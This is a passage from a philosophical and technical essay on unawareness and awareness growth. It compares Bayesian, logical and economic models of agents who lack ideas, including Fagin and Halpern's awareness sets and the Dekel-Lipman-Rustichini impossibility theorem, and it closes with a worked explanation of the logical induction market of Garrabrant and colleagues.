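Sometimes a person did have the opinion all along. In one of Romanovskiy's examples, someone choosing where to eat overlooks a Mexican restaurant near his home. He has eaten there before and had come to think, without checking, that it went bankrupt in the pandemic. When he remembers the restaurant, he may also remember his old opinion that it has probably closed, but this takes no computation. A clear case of the reduction would be one in which Ruth wrote down a complete rule in January and applied it to the Wrecker only in April. She would then have committed herself in January to a definite answer that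 she did not yet know.

Another claim is about what Ruth *ought* to do, and it requires neither a drawer nor a hidden opinion. According to *Don't choose theories*, the order in which people create theories should make no difference. When someone thinks of a new theory, people should redo their old calculations with it included, and get the result they would have got if they had known all the theories from the start. Macé and colleagues ask something similar of their updateless agent, which should revise its prior to the one it now thinks it "should have assigned" at the outset. Ruth can follow this advice by treating the Wrecker as though it had been on her list in January, but that doesn't mean it was on the list, or that anything in her mind then settled its probability. Macé and colleagues also want to allow for agents that discover new principles for setting priors, so the standard an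 agent uses to revise its prior may be as new to it as the hypothesis.

### Finer distinctions in a fixed space

De Canson also thinks the new hypothesis had a place in the agent's possibility space from the start, but for reasons unrelated to computation. Orthodox Bayesians spread the total probability over everything possible, and they require anyone who has a probability for a claim to have one for its negation, so they are already committed to a catch-all. The person with the wrapped book, who has probabilities for "novel" and "poems", must also have one for "neither", whether or not she ever expects to hear of another genre.

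Suppose she gives these 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When she hears of short stories, she splits the 0.2, perhaps into 0.15 for stories and 0.05 for anything else. If she realizes that poems can be in verse or in prose, she splits the 0.3. If she realizes that any book may be a hardback or a paperback, she splits all three numbers. De Canson treats all three changes as refinements. In each case she learns to tell apart possibilities that she had lumped together, while the old boundaries stay where they were.

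Critics say that this treats "neither" as an ordinary hypothesis when it is unintelligible. De Canson replies that if understanding a hypothesis means being able to list every instance, nobody understands "novel", and if it means recognising an instance when one turns up, people can understand "neither" too. They can even give an example by pointing to the nearest book that is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Ordinary hypotheses can also be harder to understand than this. Someone with no training in physics may give probabilities to supersymmetry, to quantum gravity and to "some other theory" while understanding none of them. And "it will not rain" looks like a catch-all, but it can be reworded as "it will be dry", which looks like an ordinary hypothesis.

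De Canson agrees with the defender of the reduction that awareness can grow without adding to the underlying space, and that a new hypothesis need not start from zero. An agent who was truly certain that nothing lay outside her list would still be stuck at zero. But Ruth never considered whether her list was complete, so de Canson could fairly say that 0.6 and 0.4 are the wrong probabilities to ascribe to her.

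The agreement does not extend to the number. The 0.2 for "neither" did not determine how much of it stories should get, so the owner of the book could give them 0.15 or 0.01 without making an arithmetic error. On the reduction, however, one of those answers might be a mistake about her own prior.

A deeper difference is that de Canson allows awareness to grow in an orthodox agent, who is logically omniscient and so has no calculations left to do. If awareness growth were logical learning, it could not happen to such an agent.

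### A new space each time

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, reject the fixed space of possibilities and think of awareness growth as replacing the old space with an entirely new one.

They build the space from the basic claims that a person is aware of. Each possibility marks every basic claim as true or false, and she keeps only those she regards as consistent. Suppose a filmgoer knows that the local cinema is showing one foreign film tonight, and she is aware of four basic claims about it: it is French, it is German, it is a thriller, and it is a comedy. She has four possibilities, such as a French thriller. When she remembers that there are also dramas, she has six. Strictly speaking, none of the original four is among the six, because each original possibility marks four claims and each new one marks five.

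This captures a real change in how Ruth's old claims are related. Before the deckhand's remark, "the rival is a Matcher" and "the rival is not a Calculator" were true in exactly the same possibilities, as far as she could see. Afterwards they were not, since a Wrecker makes only the second one true. On de Canson's picture, the two claims were never true in the same possibilities, because those possibilities always included a rival who was neither a Matcher nor a Calculator.

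Both sides can accept that a person who entertains a claim must entertain its negation, but they disagree about what the negation covers. De Canson takes it to cover everything else that is possible, while Steele and Stefánsson take it to cover only the other possibilities the agent is aware of. They doubt the wider version because it seems to require her to grasp the set of all possibilities, including those she cannot articulate. They admit that this doubt may prove too much, because abstractness comes in degrees and people have opinions about many things they can't spell out. So they let an agent entertain a catch-all if she has one in mind, but they resist building a model that requires every rational agent to have one.

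They also consider a theorist who is aware of more possibilities than the agent, and who models the whole space and assigns probability zero to the part she has missed. They grant that this may be useful for some purposes, but they aim to describe the agent's own limited perspective, and for that the extra space only complicates the model. The same reply applies to a theorist who uses a simplicity rule to assign probabilities to the missing part. His model of Ruth may be good, but it will still contain things that are not part of her view.

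Steele and Stefánsson confront something close to the reduction when they defend one of their counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism. In the example, a filmgoer who thinks that the cinema's owner is simple-minded realises that films differ in how difficult their language is, and becomes more confident that tonight's film is a thriller. A critic might say that she has only drawn a conclusion she should have drawn already. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed for the inference, but that the new idea supplied "a necessary link". If they are right, careful reasoning from her old opinions would not have been enough, because the inference depended on a difference in language that she had not yet thought of.

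## Formal models of awareness in logic and economics

Logicians and economists have built formal models of agents who, like Steele and Stefánsson's filmgoer, are missing an idea. The logicians wanted to represent imperfect reasoners, and the economists wanted to represent people who overlook possibilities. These models let us check whether someone can be unaware of a hypothesis without any fault in her logic. If she can, then someone with no logical learning left to do could still think of something new, which would count against reducing unawareness to incomplete logical knowledge.

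### Filtering what follows

Logicians usually model knowledge with a set of states, each a complete way the world could be. An agent knows a sentence if it is true in every state she can't rule out. This makes her logically omniscient. If she knows A, and A implies B, then she also knows B, because B is true in every state where A is true. She also knows every tautology, because tautologies are true in all states.

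In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985; full version 1988), Fagin and Halpern introduced awareness to avoid this result. They call the old kind of knowledge implicit. In each state, they give the agent a list of sentences, called her awareness set. She knows a sentence explicitly if she knows it implicitly and it is on the list.

Suppose Ruth's list includes the pricing formula and all the figures, and that these imply that a Calculator will charge $12. "A Calculator will charge $12" is then true in every state she can't rule out, so she knows it implicitly. But the sentence isn't on her list, so she doesn't know it explicitly. She can know the premises explicitly but not the conclusion, which the old model did not allow. Her list can also omit a tautology, or include only one of two equivalent sentences.

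The list can contain any sentences. Schipper's *Awareness* (2014) points out that it could include "A and B" but not "B and A", which might suit someone who reads search results from the top and stops at the first good one. Fagin and Halpern suggest, among other readings, that the list might hold the sentences whose truth the agent can compute within a given time. If Ruth has one evening, the sentence stating the Calculator's fare is not on the list, because the formula takes a week to work out. The list might instead hold the sentences she has the ideas for, which would include the one about the fare but not "the rival is a Wrecker".

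The model therefore represents both of Ruth's gaps in the same way, as sentences missing from a list. This only weakly supports the reduction, because the list doesn't record why a sentence is missing. Similarly, a school register that marks every absence with the same cross doesn't show whether a pupil was ill or truant.

Many models restrict the list. Under the restriction known as awareness generated by primitive propositions, the agent has a stock of basic claims, and her list contains all and only the sentences built from them. Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada's agents had such a stock. This restriction makes awareness symmetric, so the agent is aware of E exactly when she is aware of not-E, because both contain the same basic claims. Symmetry helps to distinguish being unaware of E from giving E a probability of zero. Someone who gives E a probability of zero gives not-E a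 probability of 1, whereas someone unaware of E has no opinion about either.

The restriction also brings back much of the omniscience that Fagin and Halpern wanted to remove. If Ruth explicitly knows some premises, she explicitly knows every conclusion that follows from them and is built only from her basic claims. She would know the Calculator's fare at once. Even the much milder condition that her list includes the parts of every sentence on it has a similar effect. If she explicitly knows A and "if A then B", then B is on her list as part of the longer sentence, so she explicitly knows B.

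These lists distinguish a missing idea from a missing inference fairly clearly. An agent whose list has gaps within its own vocabulary has not worked everything out, while one whose list is complete for a vocabulary smaller than the modeller's lacks ideas. The modeller still has to decide which claims are basic, so the difficulty with the rainbow-coloured car remains.

### Impossible worlds

Other logicians keep the old definition of knowledge but add impossible worlds to the states the agent can't rule out. In an impossible world, A and "if A then B" can both be true while B is false. Some of Pettigrew's personally possible worlds are impossible in this way.

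The two approaches are equivalent in that they can represent the same patterns of explicit knowledge. To replace a list with impossible worlds, one adds a world where the only true sentences are those the agent explicitly knows. The sentences true in all her worlds are then exactly the ones she explicitly knows. To replace impossible worlds with a list, one lists the sentences that are true in all her worlds, possible and impossible.

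This partly helps a defender of the reduction. Before the deckhand spoke, Ruth's list had no sentences about Wreckers, so she didn't explicitly know even that the rival either is or isn't a Wrecker. When she thinks of the Wrecker, that sentence joins her list, and because it is a tautology, she now knows it explicitly. In terms of impossible worlds, she has ruled out the worlds where it isn't true. Conceiving even a completely new idea can therefore count as ruling out worlds, which is how Pettigrew describes logical learning.

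But she learns only a triviality this way, and no number of tautologies about Wreckers would give her a reason to prefer 0.10 to 0.02.

### A student who can't answer the question

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) uses a geometry exam to show a defect in Fagin and Halpern's definition. Two students have to determine whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned the facts that the proof needs, but one does not have in mind the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. She therefore never reaches the intermediate step, that two angles in the figure add up to 60 degrees, and can't answer.

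According to the definition, however, she explicitly knows the answer. What she has learned implies that the angle is 30 degrees, so she knows this implicitly. She has just read the sentence in the exam question, so it is on her list. In general, someone who implicitly knows the premises will explicitly know the conclusion as soon as anybody asks about it, even if she is not thinking about the premises.

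Kubono and Tojo fix this by treating two worlds as indistinguishable to the student if they differ only in claims she is unaware of. In the actual world, the two angles add up to 60 degrees and the answer is 30. In a second world, the angles do not add up to 60 but the answer is still 30. The student can't tell these worlds apart, because they differ only in the sum of the two angles and she is unaware of it. In a third world, the sum is not 60 and the answer is not 30. Nobody could tell the second and third worlds apart, because the proof fails without the intermediate step. A chain of worlds the student can't tell apart therefore links the actual world to one in which the answer is not 30, so Kubono and Tojo say she does not explicitly know that it is 30. Her better prepared classmate does know, because he can tell the actual world from the other two.

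The student misses the inference because she lacks an idea. She reasons flawlessly about everything she has in mind, and in Kubono and Tojo's logic she explicitly knows every valid sentence of which she is aware. Thinking harder about those claims would not get her to 30 degrees. She is in the same position as the filmgoer.

Ruth's trouble with the formula is different, since she already has all the premises. Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave out cases like hers, such as a chess player who overlooks a checkmate.

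### Not knowing that one does not know

Economists wanted to model unawareness because people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that might happen. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) mentions someone who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and it would be absurd to say that he *knows* he doesn't know, because the question hasn't occurred to him.

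In 1994, Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini defined an agent as unaware of E if she doesn't know E and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. Ruth doesn't know what a Calculator would charge, but she knows that she doesn't, so she is aware of the matter.

The definition needs no notion besides knowledge, but it misclassifies people who are overconfident. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when it is actually losing money and hiding the losses. He doesn't know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the proposition that the firm is profitable, even though he may have thought about it a great deal. He may instead be unaware of the kind of fraud that fooled him.

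Dekel and colleagues, who work with events (sets of states), found another problem, which they illustrate with a story about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. If a man breaks in at night, the dog barks; if a strange dog breaks in, the cat howls; and if nobody breaks in, there is silence. Watson understands a bark or a howl, but silence means nothing to him, so when there is silence he can't rule out any of the three states.

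On a silent night, Watson doesn't know that a man broke in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. To know that he doesn't know, he would have to rule out the state in which a man broke in, because in that state he would know. By Modica and Rustichini's definition, he is therefore unaware of the proposition that a man broke in, which seems about right.

But the event that Watson is unaware of this consists of the silent state alone. Watson never knows that he is in the silent state, and since this is true in all three states, he knows that he never knows it. So he counts as aware of that event. On a silent night, he is therefore unaware of the event that a man has broken in, yet aware of being unaware of it. That makes no sense, because nobody could think about being unaware of a break-in without thinking about a break-in.

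Watson's mistake also looks more like a failure of inference than a lack of ideas. He knows what burglars are, and a better detective would have reasoned that an intruder would have set off one of the animals.

### The 1998 theorem

Dekel and colleagues asked whether any other definition would do better. Instead of defining unawareness, they stated three requirements that it ought to meet:

- *Plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
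- *KU introspection*: she never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.
- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

They also considered necessitation, the assumption that the agent always knows the event that contains every state. Write K(E) for the set of states in which she knows E, U(E) for those in which she is unaware of it, ¬ for "not", and Ω for the event that contains every state. Given all four assumptions, U(E) is empty for every E:

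1. U(E) is inside U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) is inside ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by plausibility applied to the event U(E).
3. K(U(E)) is empty by KU introspection, so ¬K(U(E)) is Ω. Hence ¬K(¬K(U(E))) is ¬K(Ω), which is empty by necessitation.

Suppose Ruth were unaware of the possibility that the rival is a Wrecker. She would then be unaware of her own unawareness, so she would not know that "Ruth doesn't know that she is unaware of the Wrecker" is true. But that sentence is true in every state, and necessitation requires her to know whatever is true in every state.

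Dropping necessitation doesn't help if the agent still knows everything that follows from what she knows, an assumption called monotonicity. Every event implies Ω, so if she knew any event, she would also know Ω. But the first steps of the proof show that an agent who is unaware of something does not know Ω. An agent who is unaware of even one event would therefore know nothing.

Necessitation and monotonicity together make up logical omniscience. So if the three requirements hold in every state of a single state space, an agent can be unaware of something only if she is not logically omniscient.

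The theorem shows that, in such a model, unawareness involves a failure to know some tautology. This seems to support the reduction, but it doesn't show that computing would correct the failure. As Schipper notes, someone might not know a tautology because she hasn't worked it out or because she lacks one of the ideas in it. Before April, Ruth did not know that if the rival is a Wrecker then it is a Wrecker. She lacked the idea of a Wrecker and had not been stuck on the proof.

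### Many state spaces instead of one

In a single state space, every tautology is true in every state, so all tautologies are the same event. An agent who knows one therefore knows them all. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the theorem by using many state spaces, each with its own vocabulary.

Schipper illustrates the method with the owner of a firm whose shares are worth $100. A lawsuit would lower their value by $20, and a new use for the firm's product would raise it by $20. The owner has thought of the lawsuit, though he doesn't know whether it will come. He has never thought of the new use. (In the full example, a potential buyer has thought only of the new use.) Two basic claims give four state spaces with nine states between them:

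| Vocabulary | States |
|---|---|
| lawsuit and new use | both; lawsuit only; new use only; neither |
| lawsuit | lawsuit; no lawsuit |
| new use | new use; no new use |
| none | one blank state |

The spaces form a lattice, ordered by how much one can express in them. A projection maps each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one by dropping whatever one can't express in the poorer space. The state "new use only" becomes "no lawsuit" in the lawsuit space and "new use" in the new-use space.

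The event that there is a lawsuit contains the state "lawsuit" and the two states in the richest space that project onto it. The event that there is no lawsuit also contains three states. The other three states belong to neither event, because their vocabulary has no term for lawsuits.

Whatever is actually the case, the owner considers only two states possible, "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" in the lawsuit space. He knows an event if it contains both of them. He doesn't know that there will be a lawsuit, but he knows that he doesn't know, because the event that he doesn't know contains all six states with lawsuits in their vocabulary, including his two. The event that he doesn't know about the new use contains the six states with the new use in their vocabulary, and neither of his two states is among them. So he doesn't know that there will be a new use, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

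He meets all three of Dekel and colleagues' requirements, and he knows Ω, the event that contains all nine states, so necessitation also holds. The proof fails at its last line because "He does not know that he is unaware of the new use" is now an event with six states, not nine, and he can fail to know it while still knowing Ω. For the same reason, he can know that there will or won't be a lawsuit without knowing that there will or won't be a new use.

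The owner makes every inference his vocabulary allows. He works out that the shares must be worth either $80 or $100, but no amount of thinking would lead him to $120. Holliday, who builds a related model, describes such agents as "logically perfect within the domain of their awareness". They still don't know all the consequences of what they know, because some involve concepts they lack. For example, every Nash equilibrium in game theory is also a correlated equilibrium, but someone who knows that two players will play a Nash equilibrium, and has never encountered the concept of correlated equilibrium, won't conclude that they will play one.

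The owner is hard to fit into the reduction because he has no computing left to do. He is still missing a tautology by the standard of the richest space, though his logic is perfect by that of the lawsuit space. But the richest space is part of the modeller's description. As Schipper explains, the owner's own picture of his situation consists of the lawsuit space and the blank state beneath it.

If the owner does think of the new use, he moves to the richest space and each of his two states splits in two, which is refinement. Expansion is harder to model, because every state in a richer space has to project onto some state in each poorer one. A state with a Wrecker can't project onto a state with a Matcher or a Calculator. To model Ruth this way, we have to give her old space a state in which the rival is neither, and say that she had wrongly ruled it out. On this model, she had a false belief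 as well as a missing idea. De Canson would probably not object, since on her view "neither" was in Ruth's space from the start.

Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo proved that one can translate any lattice model into a model with Fagin and Halpern's awareness sets and back again, provided that primitive propositions generate the agents' awareness and that the agents know what they are aware of. Logicians trying to weaken omniscience and economists trying to keep it thus arrived at the same description of unawareness.

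Unawareness can also do more harm than it does in the owner's case. Spyros Galanis's *Unawareness of Theorems* (2013) uses several state spaces but allows an otherwise rational agent to make mistakes because she is unaware of a theorem. Like the geometry student, she can then be wrong about things she does have in mind.

### Keeping a single space

Some philosophers think Dekel and colleagues gave up on the single state space too soon. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, point out that the proof needs the three requirements to hold in every state. But modellers include some states only to represent what people believe. For instance, a model of rational people who doubt one another's rationality needs states in which they are irrational, though nobody expects these states to occur. The reasons for the three requirements apply only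 to the states the model is supposed to describe.

Fritz and Lederman construct a model with one such real state and two that exist only to represent the agent's thoughts. In the real state she is unaware of an event, all three requirements hold, and she knows every tautology. The drawback is that in one of the other states she knows that she is unaware of that event. It is hard to imagine being in that state, but Fritz and Lederman reply that it only helps specify what she knows in the real one. Dekel and colleagues are in a weak position to object, since they also suggest using imaginary states, in which "p or not p" fails.

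This reply blocks the inference from unawareness to bad logic, even in a single state space. But Fritz and Lederman then raise a new problem. Suppose awareness is symmetric and anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of both its parts. If an agent is aware of E, she is aware of "E and Ω", which is the same set of states, and so she is aware of Ω. By symmetry, she is then aware of the empty event. But the empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F", so she is aware of F, whatever F is.

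They avoid the problem by separating three things that people mean by awareness: attending to a claim, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. In a single state space, "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" is the same event as "there is a sheep and there is no sheep", so someone with no concept of a black hole can conceive of that event by thinking about sheep. She can therefore conceive of a conjunction without conceiving of what looks like one of its parts. The assumption about conjunctions thus fails for conceiving, and it fails for attention too. It may well hold for processing, which is a relation to sentences, since anyone who can process a long sentence can usually process its parts.

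So the single state space can represent missing attention and missing concepts, but perhaps not unfinished computation. If awareness growth were just more computation, one would expect a model that cannot represent unfinished computation to fail for awareness growth as well.

On the other hand, Fritz and Lederman's treatment of probability is very close to the reduction. They start with a full probability distribution over the fixed space, sort the states into groups, and let the agent use only the probabilities of events that don't divide a group. When her attention widens, the groups become smaller and she uses more of the distribution. If Ruth were like this agent, the Wrecker would have had a probability all along.

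They propose this as a model of limited attention, including failures of recall, and it fits the diner who had forgotten about the Mexican restaurant. But the modeller stipulates the distribution, so the model doesn't show that the distribution also covers ideas the agent has never had. The agent also starts to use the probability that was already there without computing it.

Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, also keeps the single space, but he rejects different requirements for belief than for knowledge. For belief, he rejects KU introspection, because someone might be persuaded by a philosophical theory that nobody is ever aware of any proposition. They would then falsely believe that they are unaware of a proposition they have been discussing for weeks.

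This doesn't work for knowledge, because nobody can know a falsehood, so in that case Elliott rejects plausibility. "I do not know that I am unaware of E" is true in every state. In a single state space, it is therefore the same proposition as "it is raining or it isn't", which anyone can know without having E in mind. This sounds odd, but such models have always had this kind of implication. In them, a mathematician who spent years on the Riemann hypothesis already knew the proposition, and only failed to know that those words expressed it. Elliott concludes that the theorem raises no new difficulty.

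Elliott's way of saving the single space does little to help a defender of the reduction. If all necessary truths are one proposition, which everybody knows, then computation can reveal only facts about sentences. The single space therefore can't represent the logical learning that awareness growth is supposed to be.

He also argues that computing can't make up for a missing concept. He imagines two people with mental maps of Australia, only one of which has a symbol for kangaroos in its key. A blank north coast on that map means that there are no kangaroos there, while on the other map it means nothing about kangaroos. Both maps show Sydney on the south-east coast, which implies that either Sydney is there or there are kangaroos in the north. But the person whose map lacks the symbol can't use this implication, and "no amount of reasoning with the distinctions that he does have" will show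 him what is missing.

But Ruth had the concepts of an owner, a grudge and a loss. Elliott counts people as aware of anything they could put together from the concepts they have, so by his standard Ruth was aware of the Wrecker before the deckhand spoke. She lacked attention, in Fritz and Lederman's sense. The argument from the maps therefore applies to the chemist of 1800 who had no concept of an electron, but not to Ruth.

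### Four kinds of agent

An agent can lack ideas, fail to draw inferences, or do both or neither. Fagin and Halpern's lists can represent all four cases, depending on which sentences they contain. Most of the other models were made to represent only one of these cases.

| | Aware of every basic claim | Unaware of some basic claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Logically perfect about what she is aware of** | The standard single state space, with no awareness set | The lattice of Heifetz and colleagues; the repaired logic of Kubono and Tojo |
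| **Logically imperfect** | Impossible worlds; a list of the sentences she can evaluate in time | An unrestricted list of the kind Fagin and Halpern allow, with gaps both inside and outside her vocabulary |

If the formula and the Wrecker were Ruth's only gaps, she would start in the bottom right cell. Running the formula would move her to the cell above, where the owner of the firm is. Thinking of the Wrecker instead would move her to the cell on the left, and she would still have a week's work to do on the formula.

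## How logical induction sets and revises probabilities

The models from logic and economics specify which sentences Ruth knows, but not how confident she should be of the formula's result during the week it takes to work out, or how that confidence should change. Garrabrant and colleagues answer both questions with a market. Their algorithm runs a growing number of simple programs that trade on mathematical sentences, and it sets each day's prices so that the programs together can make almost no money.

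### Sentences as shares

A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner prices "the formula returns a cut" at 50 cents, anyone may buy the share from her or sell it to her at that price. A trader who thought the sentence 70 per cent likely would expect to gain 20 cents by buying. The price at which she will either buy or sell therefore serves as her probability for the sentence.

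Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. Each day the reasoner fills in that day's column with her probabilities, and she may give any sentence a different probability than she did before. This separates what she already believes from what she could work out.

Logical knowledge reaches the market through a deductive process, a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws one. The standard example releases, by day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Ruth's deductive process might be an accountant who works through formulas and reports each result as he finishes it. The sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image, and the market's prices would then respond to facts outside mathematics. The process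 is slow in either case, and a good market should give true sentences high prices before the process releases them.

The market uses worlds to value shares that have not yet paid out. Each world marks every sentence as true or false. A world is plausible on a given day if it agrees with everything the accountant has reported so far and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". No plausible world makes both A and "not A" true, but a world in which the formula returns both a cut and a hold is plausible until the accountant reports that the formula can't return both. Many plausible worlds are therefore impossible, as are some of Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, though his can also break the truth tables.

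### Traders

A trader is a procedure that turns the history of prices, including today's, into orders. An order to buy three shares of A at 40 cents and sell two of B at 30 cents costs $1.20 minus 60 cents, or 60 cents.

The size of an order can depend on the prices. One simple trader compares the prices of A and "not not A", buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price gap in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 45, it buys 0.05 shares of A and sells 0.05 shares of "not not A". Both pay the same in every plausible world, so the trader is certain to gain a quarter of a cent. It doesn't need to estimate whether A is true, and it would trade the same way whatever A was about.

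A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, because today's prices and today's orders depend on each other. For the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", a trader might buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price. It would trade at every price, so no price could balance its orders. A trader that buys at some prices and sells at others, but whose orders vary continuously, must order zero shares at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues build their trading rules from prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by anything smaller than 1.

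The criterion also limits computing time. It covers only efficient traders, whose number of steps on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial time). With a limit of n², a trader can take 10,000 steps on day 100. A trader that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ that day, so the criterion does not cover it.

### What counts as exploiting the market

On any day, a trader's cash and shares have a total value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above, so that it can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

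Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. After nine purchases, the trader is down $4.50 in any plausible world where the sentence is false. From day 10 there is no such world, so every share is worth $1. The trader is $5 ahead after that day's purchase and $500 ahead after the purchase on day 1,000. It exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed $4.50 while its profits grow without limit. A trader that bought one share a day in a sentence the process never settled would not exploit the market, because its possible losses would grow along with its possible profits.

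A trader can exploit the market even with sentences that never pay out. Suppose the axioms imply "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process releases "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices did not change, the trader could repeat the purchase indefinitely.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion. The criterion is much weaker than the traditional Dutch book requirement, which forbids even one sure loss. A logical inductor may lose any finite sum to any trader, and it may lose without limit to traders that are too slow to count as efficient.

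### The TradingFirm and the MarketMaker

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every deductive process, some computable prices satisfy the criterion. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many efficient traders, and each may find a different fault in the prices. They therefore merge the traders into one and choose prices that this trader cannot exploit.

The construction starts with a list of all efficient traders. No general test can determine whether a program always runs in polynomial time, so the construction pairs every program with every polynomial and runs the program each day for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced valid orders by then, it places no orders that day. Every efficient trader appears on the list, often many times.

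Trader k places no orders until day k, so there are three traders on day 3 and four on day 4. The proof uses this delay only to keep each day's work finite, though the daily additions tempt people to read new traders as new hypotheses. A trader loses at most a fixed sum by missing the first few days, so one that would have exploited the market without the delay still does.

A procedure called the Budgeter then stops each trader from losing more than a budget of b dollars. For each plausible world, let V be the value of the trader's past trades and L the amount today's orders would lose. The Budgeter multiplies today's orders by

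1 / max(1, L / (b + V)),

using whichever plausible world makes this factor smallest. If the budget is $3, and in some world the trader has already lost $1 and would lose another $4 today, it has $2 left to cover $4, so the Budgeter halves its orders. From the next day it blocks the trader for good, because the original orders would have lost $5.

A budget below $5 would hold back a good trader that needs $5 to get started, so the algorithm runs every trader with every whole-dollar budget at once. A trader that exploits the market can lose only a limited amount, and the Budgeter never changes its orders when its budget is above that amount.

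The TradingFirm adds all these budgeted traders together. It gives trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), so its orders on day n are

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (trader k's orders on day n, with budget b).

The sum over budgets is infinite, but by any given day the traders can have lost only a limited amount. Budgets larger than that amount make no difference, so the firm can add up their weights in one step.

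If every budgeted trader lost everything, the firm would lose $2, the sum of 2^(−k−b) × b over all k and b. Trader 3 with a budget of $4 has a weight of 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. If it makes $1,280, it contributes $10 to the firm. The others can cost the firm at most $2, so the firm is at least $8 ahead. In general, if any efficient trader exploits the market by making unlimited profit, the firm does too, however small that trader's weight.

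The last procedure, the MarketMaker, receives the firm's orders as a function of today's prices and looks for prices at which those orders can't make money. We can imagine raising each price by the number of shares the firm buys at that price, or lowering it by the number it sells, while keeping it between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous because the orders are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

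At those prices, the firm buys shares in a sentence only if their price is already $1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise it. Likewise, it sells only at a price of zero. A share pays at most $1, so buying one for $1 cannot make a profit, and neither can giving one away. The firm therefore gains nothing in any world, plausible or not.

The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the MarketMaker tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The firm's total gain always stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, and so no efficient trader does either.

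The day's prices form the inductor's belief state. It lists only sentences the firm trades that day, and every other sentence counts as priced at zero. The prices alone therefore don't show whether trading has set a sentence's price at zero or no trader has traded it yet.

### A market in one sentence

Suppose a market trades only the sentence "the formula returns a cut", at a price of p dollars per share. Trader 1 orders 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. Trader 2 orders 0.3 − p shares, but it has not started trading on day 1. The price at which trader 1 orders zero shares that day is 90 cents.

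Trader 2 joins on day 2. Neither trader has come close to losing $1, so the budgets don't matter yet. Trader 1's weights add up to 1/2 over all its budgets, and trader 2's add up to 1/4. The firm's orders cancel when

½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.

This gives 0.525 = 0.75p, so the price is 70 cents. This is the weighted average of trader 1's 0.9 and trader 2's 0.3, with trader 1 counting twice as much. At 70 cents, trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.4. Both amounts are 0.1 after weighting.

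Repeated adjustment would also find this price. At 50 cents the firm orders 0.15 shares, which raises the price to 65 cents. At 65 cents it orders 0.0375 shares, which raises the price to 68.75 cents, and so on towards 70. With many sentences, such adjustments can cycle without settling on prices. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a solution exists, so the MarketMaker has to search for it.

The MarketMaker only has to find a price close enough to 70 cents to keep the firm's gain within a daily limit. On day 2 the limit is 25 cents, and any price from 26 cents to $1 meets it. By day 9 the limit is about a fifth of a cent, and the price must be within a cent of 70 cents. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the MarketMaker finds the exact solution every day.

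On day 5, the accountant reports that the formula does return a cut. Ruth would at once raise her probability to 1. The market price stays at 70 cents, because neither trader's rule mentions the accountant, and the MarketMaker doesn't consult the released sentences either. They affect this market only through the Budgeter. Trader 2 has been selling 0.4 shares a day, and in every plausible world each sale now loses 30 cents a share, or 12 cents a day. By the end of day 9 it has lost 96 cents. On day 10 the Budgeter cuts back the version with a $1 budget, and from day 11 it blocks that version completely. The versions with larger budgets follow, and the price rises as they drop out:

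| Versions of trader 2 still trading | Their total weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1/4 | $0.70 |
| budgets of $2 and above | 1/8 | $0.78 |
| budgets of $3 and above | 1/16 | $0.83 |
| none (in the limit) | 0 | $0.90 |

With only these two traders, the price would never pass 90 cents, but the full list also contains traders that read the accountant's reports. Suppose trader 3 orders 1 − p shares of any sentence the accountant has confirmed. Once trader 2 has gone, the price settles at 92 cents. Trader 1 now sells at a loss, but it loses only 0.16 cents a day, so even a $1 budget would last more than 600 days.

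A bolder version of trader 3 multiplies its orders by the day number. This is safe because buying confirmed sentences never loses money in any plausible world. On day 100, without trader 2 in the market, this version holds the price within half a cent of $1.
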